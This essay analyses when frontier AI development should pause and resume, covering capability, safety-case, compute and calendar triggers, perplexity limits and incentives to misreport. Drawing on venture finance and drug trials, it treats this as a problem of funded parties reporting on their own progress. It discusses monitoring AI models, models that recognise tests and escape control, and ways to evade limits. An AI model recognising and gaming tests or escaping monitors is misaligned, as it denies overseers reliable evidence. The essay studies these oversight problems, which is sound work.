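| Gan | Safety research | A catastrophe | Customer services, and the lead over a rival | An early pause loses most of its value if safety research achieves little |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passing | Adoption, in some sectors | Output, though a patient society loses little | Patience pays less if damages are small or only use reveals harm |
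| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time passing and use | Any increase in the technology | Postponed gains | The limit rises as good news arrives |
| Jones | They know the risk already | Extinction | Economic growth | People should use AI for longer if consumption keeps its value or AI saves lives |
| Bostrom | Safety work | A failed launch | Deaths of people now alive | Haste becomes a mistake if future generations count |

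These models differ widely in how much value is lost by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, at the faster growth rate, society loses about 0.2 percent of the technology's value for each year of delay. In Bostrom's, it loses about 2.5 percent, because that share of people die each year. The example in the last section assumed a loss of 15 percent a year, so a year's pause was worthwhile only if it produced a test that catches at least 22 percent of unsafe models. At 2.5 percent a year, the test would need to catch only about 3 percent.

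Yet Bostrom would launch at once in many cases, despite that low cost of delay, because in his model people lose 40 years of life if the launch fails and gain 1,360 if it succeeds. In the example, by contrast, a catastrophe costs four times as much as a success is worth. If a catastrophe only wiped out the gain, going ahead now at the example's 10 percent risk would be worth 90 (0.9 × 100). Waiting a year at Bostrom's cost of delay would be worth at most 87.75 (0.975 × 90), so even a perfect test would not justify the pause. Two people who agree on the risk, the progress of safety research and the cost of delay could therefore still disagree about a pause, because one of them thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than never having the technology.

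## What should trigger a pause or allow scaling to resume?

A ceiling on monthly hazard, like the one in Gan's model, works only if someone can estimate the hazard. In practice, a rule has to depend on things people can observe. The rules that AI companies and their critics proposed in November 2026 use four: what a model can do in tests, whether reviewers accept its safety case, how much computing power a company uses, and the date.

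| Trigger | What someone must observe | How early it acts | Which way it errs | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Test results, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network | During training or just after it | Towards false passes if tests miss an ability, or false stops if the developer sets the trigger low as a precaution | Safeguards that match the ability |
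| Judged safety case | A written argument and the evidence for it | Usually after training, before use or release | Towards false stops if reviewers insist on proof, or false passes if they have no agreed standard and are under pressure | The reviewers' approval |
| Computing power | Chip-hours, and what the company used them for | Before training begins | Both ways, because quantity is a poor guide to danger | A decision to raise the limit |
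| Calendar | When training ended, and how the company has used the model since | On a date known in advance | False stops during the wait, false passes after it | The passage of time |

The earliest triggers rely on the crudest evidence. A company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need before it starts, when stopping costs little and there is no dangerous model to steal. But computing power is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, and it becomes a worse one as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a limit left unchanged for two years will allow models that would have needed nine times the limit when it was set. A safety case can draw on everything people know about the finished model, but by then there is a model that could be stolen.

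If the evidence is unclear, a company can usually keep scaling under a capability test but should stop under a safety case. Much of the appeal of fixed limits is that they depend on chip-hours or dates, which are rarely unclear.

### How many of the passed models are unsafe?

Suppose 1,000 models reach a gate and 100 of them are unsafe. The test catches 80 percent of the unsafe models and wrongly stops 10 percent of the safe ones. It lets through 20 unsafe models and 810 safe ones, so 2.4 percent of the models that pass are unsafe (20/830). In general, the unsafe share of passed models is

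*u*(1 − *d*) / [*u*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *u*)(1 − *b*)]

where *u* is the share of all models that are unsafe, *d* is the share of unsafe models that the test catches, and *b* is the share of safe models that it stops. The table keeps *b* at 10 percent.

| Share of all models that are unsafe | Unsafe share of passed models, if the test catches 80% | Unsafe share of passed models, if it catches 40% | Safe share of stopped models, if it catches 80% |
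|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 93% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 6.9% | 53% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 22% | 23% |
| 50% | 18% | 40% | 11% |

A pass therefore means less as models become more dangerous, even if the test stays as accurate. With the stakes used earlier, $20 billion of benefits against a $500 billion catastrophe, a model should go ahead only if its chance of being unsafe is below 4 percent. A pass from the better test is enough if no more than about 16 percent of all models are unsafe. Above that, even models that pass should not go ahead without further evidence.

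The last column shows why a gate can lose support while still useful. When only 1 percent of models are unsafe, 93 percent of the models the gate stops are safe, and the staff who built them will probably conclude that the test is broken.

The rule for resuming can also make a good test unreliable. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe model 20 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and a company may resubmit a stopped model as often as it likes. An unsafe model that nobody has improved then has a 49 percent chance of passing within three attempts (1 − 0.8³). The company should therefore have to show what it changed before it tries again.

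### The proposals of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements, two of which concern triggers. One would forbid companies to go past set capability thresholds until safety and security had caught up. It has the same if-then form as Anthropic's 2023 promise, but the government would enforce it on every company at the frontier. The other would let the government stop a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects this power to involve contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped, but supports it as better than trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves.

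The other element is a waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes as one of several voluntary experiments. The company may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

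The waiting period slows research more when AI is improving faster. Suppose that AI does all of a company's research and that the AI's productivity doubles every 60 days. Having to use 14-day-old models then slows the company's research by about 15 percent. If productivity doubled every 14 days, the same wait would halve the speed of research. Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

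But the wait ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. By itself, it gives researchers time to examine a model but sets no standard for what they must find before the company may use it. A company could also try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps and arguing that none of them brought "significantly greater capabilities".

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, starts from the principles that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be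 or how a developer would pass the check.

In a short commentary, Downes (2026) read the proposal as setting no limits. That reading is harsh, but the first principle does lack a fixed ceiling, since it allows the limit to rise as people become more capable or more confident in safety. The second could become a real condition for scaling once someone sets numerical thresholds. Developers can at least test monitoring, for example by making some models misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitors detect it.

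### Perplexity as a common measure

If several companies are to stop at the same threshold, they need a shared way to measure how close they are to it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training models to predict a very large body of text.

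Log-perplexity is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 37 percent chance would score 0.99, and one that always gave it a 45 percent chance would score 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50 percent.

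Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Over the same range of scores, Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to recognise tests more often. In the error-rate table, that would be a move from the 80 percent column towards the 40 percent one, at a time when the share of unsafe models may be rising.

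Developers can track perplexity throughout pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A limit based on perplexity could therefore take effect before the model is finished. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason.

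A perplexity limit also has serious gaps. Perplexity measures only pretraining, but much of a model's ability comes from later training, such as reasoning training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped little of the progress between them.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. It uses perplexity and release date to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models on a general index of capability. The models all have publicly available weights and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. If this holds for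 the leading companies, a year's progress would take nearly two years under the limit, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 140. A model that splits the passage into 140 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0, while one that splits it into 200 tokens has 0.7 and so appears close to the danger zone. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and Ivanov's study made a similar adjustment.

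Deliberate evasion would be harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any word containing that letter, but it could be extremely capable. A rule based on perplexity would therefore also need a capability test.

### The case against waiting for a safety case

On the day both proposals appeared, the AI Futures Project published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a critique of a popular alternative. Under that alternative, before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company would halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

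Westover first supposes that a magic box could identify exactly which deployments would cause direct harm. Even then, the rule would not account for theft, because someone who steals a company's training methods can build a dangerous model elsewhere even if the company never builds one. The rule would also trigger a pause too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, even though the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

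Faster progress gives a company less time to react. The sixfold margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy lasts almost ten months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, but less than five months if progress is twice as fast (81-fold a year). To keep the same reaction time, a company would have to set its trigger much earlier.

Requiring approval only for deployment could also make the danger harder to see, because companies would have a reason to keep their best models in-house and the public would know less about what AI can do. Other companies and countries also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. Slowing down now is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice.

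Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Without the magic box, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. They might favour some companies over others, and companies could continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. OpenAI supports safety cases but acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

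Some of the critique applies only to gates at deployment. A safety case could also cover security, and OpenAI wants documentation before training continues, which would catch problems earlier. Amodei's thresholds would also require better security. But earlier documentation and better security would not fully prevent the theft of methods, because a research idea can leak before anyone has trained a model that must pass a gate.

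As a stopgap, Westover would prefer domestic rules that need less judgement. One would make companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research and development. Another would ban them from using any model made after January 2026 for that work. A third would limit the computing power they spend on it, perhaps to zero. Researchers would use the time to develop a science of risk assessment.

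### What fixed limits ignore

Fixed limits don't change in response to new evidence. A six-month lag would last six months whether researchers found a reliable way to monitor models next month or discovered a serious flaw. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. OpenAI similarly wrote in a policy statement that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that the best rule changes as evidence arrives.

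Fixed limits can also stop safe work. A ban on using newer models for AI research would cover harmless tasks such as fixing bugs in a training program. A cap on computing power for research would restrict some safety work, because experiments that make a model more reliable often make it more capable too.

How far this counts against fixed limits depends on how good the reviewers are. In the earlier example, letting a safe model through gains $20 billion and letting an unsafe one through loses $480 billion, while stopping everything gains and loses nothing. Suppose 10 percent of models are unsafe and reviewers wrongly stop a tenth of the safe ones. Their decisions are worth, in billions of dollars per model,

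16.2 − 48(1 − *d*)

Reviewing models is better than stopping everything only if the reviewers catch more than 66 percent of the unsafe ones. That threshold falls to 29 percent if 5 percent of models are unsafe and rises to 91 percent if 30 percent are. A temporary limit only delays the safe models, so reviewers would have to catch somewhat more than these percentages for review to be better than a temporary limit.

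Nobody knows what share of unsafe models a safety case would catch, because measuring this would require a set of models whose danger is already known. Westover's case for fixed limits is therefore strongest for models that are likely to be dangerous and weakest for small improvements to familiar ones. Westover accepts that a competent organisation would ideally judge the right pace at every moment, but thinks nobody could agree on such an arrangement or write it into law. Westover also worries that safety cases might cause overly long pauses, which would let an adversary build powerful AI first.

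### How much delay the fixed limits buy

A rule can be easy to verify and still do very little to slow AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, points out that any rule that slows AI must either reduce an input, such as computing power or labour, or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. The project has estimated the effect of several rules, mostly with its own model of how AI will speed up AI research.

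| Rule | Estimated delay | What arrives later | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | All other research continues |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks, then about 4 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research, then AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | The company keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress |
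| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months, then 3.5 to 5 months | The same two milestones | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development | The cap starts in January 2027 |

Lifland's figures for the first three rules are medians, and those for the longer waiting period come from very wide distributions. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week postponement is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's researchers, who are in this position now, can keep improving their methods while the run is on hold. It does not count against the postponement as a way to gain time for security work, which was its stated purpose.

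The estimates for the waiting periods may be too high, because they assume that even small improvements trigger a waiting period. If the rule covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, as Amodei proposes, companies could use small upgrades immediately.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, but looked further ahead to superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that this waiting period would not provide that much time. Because the two analyses share a model, their result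 does not independently confirm Lifland's.

The computing cap has a larger effect because it restricts most of the research itself. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, capability research uses 64 percent of computing power and serving customers uses 19 percent. Under a cap, most of the research computing would move to customers and safety work. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, classify it as capability research or not, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would verify them. Any work that made models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also made them safer. Larsen and Dean admit that this boundary is hard to define and that they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

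A simple calculation gives a delay of about the same length. Cutting the research share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research computing by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 15 percent of the total will equal the original 64 percent after about 12 and a half months. This leaves out the way AI speeds up research, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows a weakness of capping a share. A company that buys more chips for its customers is also allowed to do more research. Westover suggests instead capping research at 10 percent of the computing spending at the end of 2026. That allowance would stay the same however many chips the company bought, although better training methods would still let the company do more with it each year.

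## What goes wrong when the funded party reports its own progress?

Most of the triggers in the last section depend on the AI company's own reports, such as its test results, its safety case or its log of chip-hours. The company gains when those reports let it continue, so it is tempted to slant them. Founders face the same temptation when they report to investors who are deciding whether to pay the next instalment, and economists have studied the losses it causes and how a contract can limit it.

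Return to the project that costs 20 now and 80 after a test, and has a 30 percent chance of paying 250. A founder who makes a failing project look like a good one does the same damage as a test that lets it through. If a share *m* of failing projects passes the gate this way, the project is worth

31 − 56*m*

which reaches zero when *m* is about 0.55. An investor who expects more manipulation than that should refuse to pay even the first 20.

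An investor who has already paid the 20 will tolerate a much higher *m*. After a pass, the chance of success is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*m*), and releasing the 80 makes sense as long as that chance is above 32 percent (80/250). The investor therefore keeps releasing the 80 until *m* reaches about 0.91. Between 0.55 and 0.91, releasing the 80 after a pass is sensible, but the investment as a whole loses money on average.

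A founder chooses how much to manipulate a progress report, and has more reason to do so when more money depends on it. Unintentional errors in a test do not get worse as the stakes rise.

### Diverting the money and hiding the lesson

A founder who secretly pockets an instalment also leaves the investor too pessimistic about the project, as the first section described. Bergemann and Hege calculate how much the investor must pay to prevent this.

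Suppose each instalment is $1 million. A good project has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period that the founder spends the money properly, and success pays $30 million. Both sides start with a 50 percent belief that the project is good. If the founder were certain to be honest, the investor should continue until that belief falls below one sixth, which takes eight failures.

If the two sides instead agree on one instalment at a time, the investor must expect to get $1 million back. The founder must also expect at least $1 million from trying, or she will keep the money. The project's expected payoff has to cover both amounts, so funding stops after four failures, when the belief falls below one third.

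The investor can promise several instalments in advance, earn more from the early ones and accept a loss on the later ones. But the founder can then pocket the current instalment and make her attempt with the next one. Doing so would leave her more optimistic than the investor about that attempt, so the investor has to pay her extra not to do it. Bergemann and Hege call this extra pay a learning rent.

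By their formula, with four guaranteed instalments and no discounting, the founder must expect to earn $4.9 million, although she could steal only $4 million by diverting everything. With eight instalments, she must expect to earn $13.9 million, more than twice the project's expected net value of $6.4 million. The investor can therefore afford only four instalments and part of a fifth. A good project then has about a 62 percent chance of succeeding before the money stops, compared with 83 percent if the investor could see what the founder was doing.

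In this model, hidden behaviour leads to false stops, and Bergemann and Hege suggest several ways to reduce them. An investor who can pay to check how the founder spends the money should do so towards the end. The project may have succeeded by then, which saves the cost of checking, and a founder who expects late checks gains less by putting off the work. Dividing the project into intermediate results also helps, because the founder has to produce the first result before she gets money for the second.

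### Dressing up the results

A founder can also spend the money properly and then make the results look better than they are. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) calls this window dressing. The investor's right to abandon the project creates the incentive, because a better short-term result makes abandonment less likely. In an earlier version, Cornelli and Yosha found that the founder always manipulates the short-term result when the financing is a plain mixture of debt and equity.

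One remedy for exaggerated reports is a convertible security, which the investor can hold as debt or exchange for shares. The investor converts when the results look very good, which leaves the founder with a smaller part of the profits, so exaggerating can hurt her. Suppose exaggerating has a 20 percent chance of saving the project from abandonment, which is worth 2 to the founder, and a 30 percent chance of making a middling result look good enough for the investor to convert, which costs her 3. On average she would gain 0.4 and lose 0.9, so she reports honestly. If the investor had no right to convert, she would expect only the gain and would have a reason to exaggerate.

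The founder has to decide whether to exaggerate before she knows how the project is going. Zwart (2015), in *Funding real options under adverse selection and moral hazard*, points out that the mechanism depends on this timing. A founder who already knew the result was bad would risk much less by reporting it as better than it was.

Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, studies a different remedy, paying the founder when the project stops. In the staged version of the model, a good project always passes the gate and a bad one passes with probability *m*. The founder chooses *m* at a cost of ½*km*², where a higher *k* means that manipulation is harder. If *a* is the chance that the project is good, *B* is what continuing is worth to her personally and *Y* is her payment if the investor stops, she chooses

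*m* = (1 − *a*)(*B* − *Y*) / *k*

Suppose *B* is 10 in the opening example, where *a* is 0.3, ignoring whatever the founder earns from a success. If manipulation is easy (*k* = 10) and the founder gets nothing when the project stops, she passes 70 percent of failing projects, and the investor expects to lose 8.2. Paying her 10 when the project stops removes her reason to manipulate. The investor pays this in 70 percent of cases, at an average cost of 7, and still expects to gain 24.

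Paying the founder when a project stops is less attractive to the investor if manipulation is hard. With *k* at 100, a founder who gets nothing on stopping passes only 7 percent of failing projects. The investor then expects to gain 27.1, compared with 24 if it makes the payment, although the payment would leave the two sides together about 3.7 better off. If the investor needs the larger return to break even, the founder can raise money only under a contract that leaves her a reason to manipulate.

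This is Laux's main result, and it makes the amount of outside money important. In Laux's numerical example, which is about replacing a founder rather than stopping a project, a venture that needs 4.78 from investors can afford only 70 percent of the exit payment that would end manipulation, so about 15 percent of unsuited founders keep their jobs. If the venture needs 4.60 instead, about 8 percent keep their jobs. Similarly, a larger second instalment makes the gate more important but leaves less money for the exit payment, so more bad projects get through.

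Laux argues that convertible securities would not solve this problem, because they reduce the founder's reward after good results, and that reward motivates her to work hard at the start. Bergemann and Hege, however, oppose paying founders who leave without succeeding, because the founder in their model is tempted to waste the money. Paying for failure makes a founder less likely to lie about the result but also less likely to try, so an investor needs to know which risk is greater.

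### Progress that only the agent can see

Investors sometimes can't see that a founder has reached a milestone. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, and everyone sees the second, which completes the project. The agent can work or divert the money, and is rewarded only if the project succeeds. Green and Taylor mention a 2006 survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

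A simple deadline works badly here. Suppose a project needs two breakthroughs, each taking six months of work on average. With one month left, an agent that has not made the first breakthrough has only a 1.2 percent chance of making both in time. With two weeks left, the chance is 0.3 percent. When the time left halves, the agent's chance of success falls to about a quarter of what it was, but the amount it can divert falls only by half, so at some point it will stop working and start taking the money.

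If the principal ends the project at a set date unless the agent reports progress, an agent without progress will claim to have some. Green and Taylor prove that the best contract uses a soft deadline. Until that deadline, the principal guarantees funding and needs no reports. It then asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent reports one, it gets a short hard deadline to finish. Otherwise the agent goes on probation, during which the principal ends the project at random, with the same chance at every moment. If the agent reports a breakthrough before the project ends, it gets the same short deadline.

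The principal keeps the agent honest by setting the hard deadline after a reported breakthrough equal to the average length of probation for an agent that never makes progress. If the deadline is six months, the termination rate on probation is one sixth a month, which gives an average of six months. An agent with no progress can therefore expect to divert money for six months whether it lies or admits the truth, so it gains nothing by lying. An agent that has made the first breakthrough prefers to report it, because it then has a 63 percent chance of finishing within six months and no longer risks sudden termination.

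Green and Taylor know of no funder that announces random termination, but they think the vague warnings in grant rules come close. The American National Institutes of Health, for example, tells researchers that a very late report puts their funding at risk. Random termination is less wasteful than it looks, because an agent on probation keeps working when an agent near a fixed deadline would give up.

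*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) examines how contractors report setbacks. A contractor who has been idle can invent a setback to explain the delay, or report a real one late. The best contract again has a soft deadline, together with a bonus for finishing early. If a setback occurs late in the project, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling the project and granting the shortest extension that would make completion possible.

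Zwart considers an agent who privately sees how good a project is and decides when to make a large investment with someone else's money. The agent shares in the gains but pays none of the cost, so it will invest at once. The investor can correct this by paying the agent to wait. If the agent owns 20 percent of a project that costs 80 and the interest rate is 5 percent, a payment of 0.8 a year (0.2 × 0.05 × 80) leads it to choose the best time to invest. But if the agent can collect that payment without working, it may do so, and the best contract then lets it invest somewhat too early.

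### What interested parties do at drug trials

Drug development has gates much like those in the models. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials also test whether it works, and Phase III trials test both in many more patients. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next.

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with young ones, which had revenues below $30 million and usually only one or two drugs in development. A manager with many drugs can stop one and move on to the next, but stopping the only promising drug may mean losing the company.

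| | Established companies | Young companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 96 |
| Share that entered Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% |
| Average share of Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% |
| Share of those Phase II drugs that entered Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% |
| Share of those Phase II drugs that won American approval | 28.6% | 8.5% |

The young companies advanced more drugs past the first gate, and those drugs did worse afterwards. The differences in how many drugs advanced are statistically significant, but the raw difference in tumour response is not.

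The pattern was strongest among young companies with at least $30 million in cash. They took 75.6 percent of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. Young companies with less cash took about half of their drugs into Phase II, and a quarter of those went on to Phase III. Some managers who were short of money apparently had to be selective, because they needed to persuade someone else to pay.

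Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that young companies' drugs were worth more when they succeeded, which might have made it rational to take more chances on them. The drugs were about as novel as those of established companies, and the seven that young companies brought to market sold less, at $108 million in their third year compared with $204 million for established companies' drugs.

The young companies may also have started with worse drugs. For every 100 drugs in Phase I, about 8 from young companies and 16 from established ones reached Phase III within these time limits. A lenient first gate cannot explain this difference by itself, because letting extra weak drugs through should not reduce the number of good ones. A lack of money for Phase III might explain it, since such a trial cost about $86 million on average. But a company with worse drugs should have stopped more of them, so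 the evidence of leniency remains fairly strong. This evidence does not show that anyone falsified a result, since the managers may have been too optimistic, a possibility that Guedj and Scharfstein's framework also allows for.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, examined 3,953 Phase II and 3,664 Phase III results from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American registry. If sponsors nudged disappointing results just far enough to count as statistically significant, there would be a spike in results just past the 5 percent threshold. Adda and colleagues found no such spike, although earlier researchers had found spikes in academic journals in several fields.

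In Phase III, however, where the financial stakes are highest, the number of results from smaller companies jumped at the threshold and stayed high beyond it. This suggests that some companies left out disappointing results rather than adjusting them slightly. The jump appeared in the main outcomes, on which approval largely depends, but not in secondary ones.

Companies also reported significant results much more often in Phase III (70.6 percent) than in Phase II (45.7 percent). For universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry, the share stayed at about 35 percent. An honest company could produce such a rise by dropping weak drugs. Suppose 45 of 100 drugs have significant results in Phase II, and a company continues with 80 percent of those and 40 percent of the others. It takes 58 drugs into Phase III, and 36 of them (62 percent) had significant results in Phase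 II.

Adda and colleagues estimated how much of the rise came from this selection. They linked trials of the same drug for the same disease across phases and calculated how likely each drug was to continue given its Phase II result. Selection accounted for just over half of the rise, leaving 48.5 percent unexplained. For the ten largest companies, it accounted for all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point rise, and that remainder was not statistically significant. For smaller companies, it accounted for only part of a 25.8-point rise.

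The estimate assumes that a drug would do about as well in Phase III as in a similar Phase II trial. Differences between the phases that the researchers did not capture could account for some of the unexplained part, but if those differences were general, they should also have appeared among the largest companies. Smaller companies may have more to gain from a misleading report and less reputation to lose.

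The two studies suggest different problems at the same gates. Young companies continued with drugs they should probably have stopped, and smaller companies may have withheld some unfavourable evidence.

### The two reports of an AI company

A founder usually wants every report to look as good as possible. An AI company at a gate reports mainly on its safeguards and its model's dangerous abilities, and it gains by overstating the first and understating the second.

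| Report on | What a company gains by reporting more | What it gains by reporting less |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Permission to train or release the next model | Very little |
| Dangerous abilities | Attention, and sometimes customers | Freedom from stricter safeguards or a pause |
| General ability | Customers, investors and staff | A wider margin below any general limit, such as one on perplexity |

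Even moderate shading adds up. Under an if-then commitment, an unsafe model gets through if the tests miss its dangerous ability, or if they find it and the company wrongly reports that its safeguards are adequate. If the first error happens with a share *u* of unsafe models and the second with a share *v* of the rest, the share that gets through is

*m* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*v*

With both errors at 30 percent, *m* is 51 percent. Under the earlier stakes, a safe model is worth $20 billion and an unsafe one loses $480 billion. If one model in ten is unsafe, a gate that never stops a safe model is worth 18 − 48*m* billion dollars per model. When *m* is 51 percent, the gate loses about $6.5 billion per model, so it would be better to stop every model. Errors of 21 percent each are enough to reduce the gate's value to zero.

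Companies have a commercial reason not to understate what their models can do. A company that tells investors its model can replace researchers will find it hard to tell a regulator that the model is far from automating research. This resembles Cornelli and Yosha's convertible security, because the claim that attracts money also has a drawback. The effect is strongest when customers want the dangerous ability itself, such as finding flaws in software. It is weak for biological weapons, because a company can advertise high programming scores and report low weapons scores without contradicting itself.

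Developers don't always understate their models' abilities, even when they have reason to. In 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest risk rating for cybersecurity, although this brought stricter duties. Other companies could probably have discovered Astra's cybersecurity abilities once they had access to the model, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide them for long.

A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Suppose a company suspects that its model has a dangerous ability, but finding it would trigger a pause that costs the company $4 billion. If the model has the ability and is released without a pause, there is some chance of a catastrophe costing society $500 billion in total, including $50 billion to the company. The company would rather not look if that chance is below 8 percent (4/50), but the public would want it to look, and to pause if it finds the ability,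 whenever the chance is above 0.8 percent (4/500).

A commitment to pause gives a company a reason to use weak tests, run them late, or give its testers little time and computing power, because the results could force it to stop. A company with no such commitment can ignore the results, so it loses only the cost of the test. A firmer promise to pause can therefore reduce what anyone learns, unless the company must also test to a set standard.

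The remedy is to penalize a company for not knowing whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy fixed a schedule for tests, and OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. If companies always had to treat uncertainty this way, one that did not test would face the same restrictions as one that found the danger. Green and Taylor's results support the general idea. They found that the principal does better when the agent can see its own progress, even though the agent could lie about it, than when neither can.

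Bergemann and Hege's hidden diversion also has a counterpart in AI pauses. Suppose a company pauses and says its staff are working on safety, but quietly moves many of them to improving its next model. After six months there is little safety progress, and outsiders conclude that people learn very little from pauses, though the company knows that hardly anyone tried. In the earlier calculation, a pause was worthwhile only if people learned enough from it, so a wasted pause could persuade the public to give up on pauses that would have worked.

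### Which remedies carry over

Most of the remedies in the models depend on a principal who controls the funding, and the public has none to withhold from an AI company, but a few remedies require only information.

| Remedy | Who has to carry it out | Closest version for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller milestones | The company, or anyone who sets the rules | Separate dates for security, monitoring and tests of safeguards |
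| Checking towards the end | Someone with access | Inspection just before the decision to continue |
| A convertible security | A funder who can take a larger share | Liability that rises with the level of safety the company claims |
| A payment for stopping | Someone willing to pay | Protected jobs and bonuses for staff whose project stops |
| Soft deadline and probation | Someone who can end the project | A government licence that may lapse |
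| A payment for waiting | Someone willing to pay | Income from existing models during the pause |

Smaller milestones are the easiest remedy to adopt. A company that must have working monitoring by March and better security by June has less room to drift for months than one that promises "adequate safeguards" by the end of the year. The milestones have to be results that an outsider could recognise, or the company will have more claims to exaggerate.

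The timing of checks needs more care than in Bergemann and Hege's model. They recommend late checks because all that an investor can lose is money. An AI model can be dangerous before its release, so it makes more sense to check shortly before each step that the company cannot undo. (Who should do the checking, and how well outsiders have done it so far, is a separate matter.)

Public registration, on the model of ClinicalTrials.gov, would also work without a funder. If companies had to register every test for dangerous abilities before running it, and then publish or explain each result, outsiders could see which results were missing. This would probably not end selective reporting, since Adda and colleagues found signs of it in the drug registry itself, but they could find those signs only because the registry existed.

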